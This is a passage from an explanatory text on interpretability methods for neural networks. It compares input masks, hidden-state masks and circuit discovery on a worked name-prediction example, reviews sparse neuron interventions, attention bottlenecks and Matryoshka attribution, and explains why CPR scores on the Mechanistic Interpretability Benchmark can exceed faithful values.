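where the average runs over the task's examples X with their answers Y, and the F on the right measures how far apart the two outputs are on one example. Like the average divergence in DiffMask's training, this score can hide large errors on single sentences. GraphMask falls between the two approaches, since it gates connections but chooses them separately for each graph.

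Contrasting inputs avoid some of the problems with blanks. In *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) run the model on a second sentence that has a different answer, and copy activations from that run into the first. Each component then only takes values that it produces on some input, which isn't true of noise or constants, but the mixture of two runs may still be unlike what the model normally computes. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports that small, reasonable-looking changes in how parts are removed often lead to significantly different faithfulness scores for circuits.

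A circuit is meant to identify the parts of a model that do the computation, but as with masks, preserving the output does not prove that the model uses those parts. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared pairs of equal-sized circuits from the same discovery method. In one set of tests, the circuit with the lower KL divergence from the full model had worse held-out performance in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. When zeros replaced the removed parts, the circuit ranked higher by faithfulness in the misranked pairs from one method had held-out performance an average of 11.75 percentage points lower than the other circuit.

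### One sentence, three answers

One of the tasks in the benchmark uses sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the next word should be "Mary". The following three-layer transformer is imaginary and serves only as an illustration, so it isn't a description of how GPT-2 or any other model solves the task. Three attention heads do all the work:

- Head A, in layer 1, checks at each name whether the same name occurred earlier. At the second "John" it finds a match and writes "John, repeated" into the state.
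- Head B, in layer 2, copies this note to the last position, where it rules out "John".
- Head C, in layer 3, copies a name that B hasn't ruled out to the last position. If B has ruled out neither name, each gets a probability of 0.5.

The output layer reads the last position and predicts "Mary" with a probability close to 1.

A token mask optimised for this sentence alone can keep just "Mary", because head C still produces the right answer when there is no other name to copy. This is hindsight bias again, since the model compared the names on the full sentence. A shared predictor that reads one position at a time has to keep both "Mary" and the first "John". In other sentences the first name is the repeated one, and the states at these two positions don't show which name will be repeated, because the model reads from left to right. The predictor also keeps the second "John", because without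 it the probability of "Mary" falls to 0.5, a divergence of 0.69 nats, which exceeds a limit of 0.5. It drops everything else, including "to", because heads B and C work at the last position whatever word is there.

The state masks follow the information as it moves. The table gives the result of a shared predictor for each layer.

| Method | What it returns |
|---|---|
| Token mask | "Mary" and both occurrences of "John" |
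| State mask after layer 1 | The states at "Mary" and at both occurrences of "John" |
| State mask after layer 2 | The states at "Mary", at the first "John" and at the last position |
| State mask after layer 3 | The state at the last position |
| Circuit | Heads A, B and C, with the edges input → A → B → C → output |

The contrasting sentence for finding the circuit repeats the other name, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave an apple to", so its answer is "John". Copying the output of any one of the three heads from the run on this sentence into the original run changes the answer to "John", so all three belong to the circuit.

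The circuit is missing the edge from the input to head C, though, which C needs to read the names that it copies. Both sentences contain both names, so replacing what C reads from the input with its counterpart from the other sentence changes nothing, and the search leaves the edge out. If the second sentence instead replaces "Mary" with "Alice", heads A and B produce the same output in both runs because "John" is the repeated name in each. The circuit then consists of head C and its edges to the input and the output. Mueller and colleagues similarly note that if the contrast in their benchmark puts in a random name, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random one. A circuit therefore explains why the model gave one answer instead of another.

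### Why neither answer fixes the other

Suppose two heads replace head C, and each supplies half of the evidence for "Mary". Every mask in the table stays the same, because the state at the last position still holds the answer, but the circuit now has four heads. An MLP could also do part of head C's work without changing any mask. In GPT-2 small, a mask can show that the final state at the last position matters, but not which of its 157 terms supplied the answer.

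The circuit likewise doesn't specify which positions matter. Head A runs at every word, and a node that stands for the whole head doesn't show that its output mattered only at the second "John". Adding "After a long day" to the start of the sentence shifts every entry in the mask but doesn't change the circuit. Researchers can give each head a separate node for each position, but such a circuit only fits sentences with the names in the same positions.

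Masking hidden states can narrow the search for a circuit. In the example, the last position becomes necessary between layers 1 and 2, so some component in layer 2 must have written something useful there. The candidates are therefore layer 2's heads and MLP at the last position. This inference depends on the mask identifying the right layer.

### Five neurons that change a verb

Some methods combine features of both approaches. De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021), in *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, reused DiffMask's machinery to find single units in a language model built on an LSTM with 1,300 hidden units. They wanted units that control whether a verb is singular or plural, and others that control whether "he" or "she" follows a sentence about a person with a certain job. The hidden state h at a chosen word becomes

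ĥ = (1 − m) · h + m · b

so here a mask value of 1 means that b replaces the unit, the reverse of DiffMask's gates. The values in b are again learned. Training minimises the ratio between the probability of the word the model prefers and that of the alternative, with an L0 penalty on the number of replaced units. Unlike DiffMask, this method looks for the few changes that reverse the output. A further cost discourages changes to the model's other predictions.

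The result is a single set of units for the whole task, like a circuit, and it acts on hidden states at chosen positions, like a state mask.

| Task | Where b replaces units | Units replaced | Predictions reversed | KL divergence from the original predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of the verb | At the subject | 5.0 | 88.8% | 0.032 |
| Number of the verb | At every word | 3.3 | 99.3% | 0.075 |
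| "He" or "she" | At the subject | 5.7 | 95.8% | 0.009 |
| "He" or "she" | At every word | 3.3 | 100% | 0.075 |

With replacement at every word, the method found two units that earlier researchers had linked to verb number by testing units one at a time. It also picked two other units in all 25 runs. Hard Concrete gates again did better than REINFORCE. They took half an hour instead of 3.6 hours and reversed 92.3% of predictions with 4.3 units, while REINFORCE reversed 87.6% with 6.0.

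These results show that changing a handful of units is enough to reverse the model's choice. They are weaker evidence that the model normally makes the choice in those units, because training can set b to extreme values. For one of the verb units, b settled at −1.00, the lowest value an LSTM hidden unit can take. De Cao and colleagues also suspect that other units store the subject's number and that the five they found only start this memory, in which case those five are only the first part of a circuit.

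### Bottlenecks on what attention writes

*From independent patches to coordinated attention* uses one measurement to find both the patches that receive information and the heads that send it. The network is ViT-Tiny, a vision transformer with 12 layers of three heads, trained to sort images into 100 classes. Before a head's output reaches a patch's state, an encoder turns it into a normal distribution, and a decoder reconstructs the output from a random draw. Training adds a penalty of β for every nat of divergence between that distribution and a standard normal one, which bounds the information that the head passes on, as in IBA. Summing the penalty over heads gives a heatmap of the patches, and summing it over patches gives a total for each head.

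The network reaches 69.2% accuracy without any attention and 78.2% with ordinary attention, so β affects accuracy fairly little, but it greatly changes how much information the heads pass. At β = 10, only one of the 36 heads passes more than 0.01 nats to any patch in the validation images. The count rises to four heads at β = 4, to 14 at β = 1 and to all 36 at β = 0.01. The one head left at β = 10 seems to mark patches that resemble others in the image. To test this, the researcher copied a patch to 4, 16 or 64 other places, and the head's message shifted further with each increase. A similar head appeared in all three training runs at β = 10.

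This identifies a component, the patches it passed information to and roughly what that information was. It doesn't cover the MLPs, which pass nothing between patches but still compute. Getting such a clear answer also requires a new network for each value of β, and a network with one working head may solve the task differently from one with 36.

### Matryoshka attribution

Arora and colleagues learn masks over the components themselves, so their method is a form of circuit discovery that works like a learned mask. Each component has a trainable score s. At every training step, the method draws a random budget k and gives the components the gates

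α = σ(s + c), with c chosen so that the gates add up to k

The component's output becomes α times its own value plus (1 − α) times its value on the contrasting input, where α is the component's gate. For three components with scores of 2, 0 and −2, a budget of 1 gives gates of 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04, and a budget of 2 gives 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. Every gate rises with the budget, so the components kept at a small budget are also kept at a larger one.

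The budget determines how much the mask keeps, so the loss needs no L0 penalty or other sparsity term. No gate reaches exactly 0, so a little of every component's original value gets through during training. The evaluation avoids this problem by ranking the components by score and fully replacing those below the cut-off.

Because the gates have to add up to k, one component's gate can rise only if others fall. A component's score rises if restoring its own value lowers the loss by more than the average across components, weighted most heavily toward those near the cut-off. Arora and colleagues prove that the first step of plain gradient descent is, on average, a version of integrated gradients. Later steps differ because they measure each component's effect in a network that is already partly masked.

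On the task with the two names, the resulting ranking mostly agrees with those of other methods on the heads that an earlier analysis of GPT-2 small identified. The exception is one head that Matryoshka attribution and other learned masks rank highly, while integrated gradients and replacing one head at a time rank it near the bottom. Redundancy could explain this difference, but the ranking alone isn't enough to show whether it does.

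The same gates can mix two versions of a model's weights, such as those from before and after fine-tuning. Arora and colleagues used this to trace a chatbot's refusals to a small share of the weight changes.

### What a score of 5.6 measures

Arora and colleagues report that the edge-ranking version of their method averages 5.6 on the official leaderboard of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, against 1.95 for the runner-up. The leaderboard computes this score, which is not a measure of accuracy, on private test data.

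For a circuit C in a model N, the benchmark computes

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the contrasting one, and ∅ is the model with every part replaced. Suppose that the full model prefers "Mary" to "John" by 3, and that replacing everything gives −3, as on the contrasting sentence. A circuit with a margin of 1.5 then has f = 4.5/6 = 0.75. A circuit with a margin of 9 has f = 2, because nothing stops a circuit from preferring the right answer more strongly than the whole model does.

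The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under f as the circuit grows from 0.1% to 100% of the edges. A circuit that matches the model's margin at every size scores about 1. The full network always has f = 1, which contributes 0.25 to the area, so an average CPR of 5.6 requires f to average about 7 over the smaller sizes. In the example, that would be a margin of 39 where the model has 3. Small circuits have little effect on the CPR because the area uses a linear scale, on which sizes up to 10% of the edges cover less than a tenth of the range.

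Mueller and colleagues intended CPR for finding the components that help the model do a task. They define a second measure, the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD), for explaining the model's whole algorithm, including the parts that work against the right answer. CMD is the area between f and 1, so 0 is best. A ranking with a CPR of 5.6 must have a CMD of at least 4.6 on the same tasks, whereas random rankings get about 0.7, so by this measure the winning circuits resemble the model less than random ones do.

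This comes from the training target more than from the method. On ten tasks, Arora and colleagues trained their component-level masks either to increase the margin or to keep the KL divergence from the original output small. The CPR was 1.67 with the margin as the target and 0.98 with the divergence, close to the 1 that a faithful copy would get. Both versions scored 0.52 on compactness, their measure of how often small circuits still score the right answer above the contrasting one.
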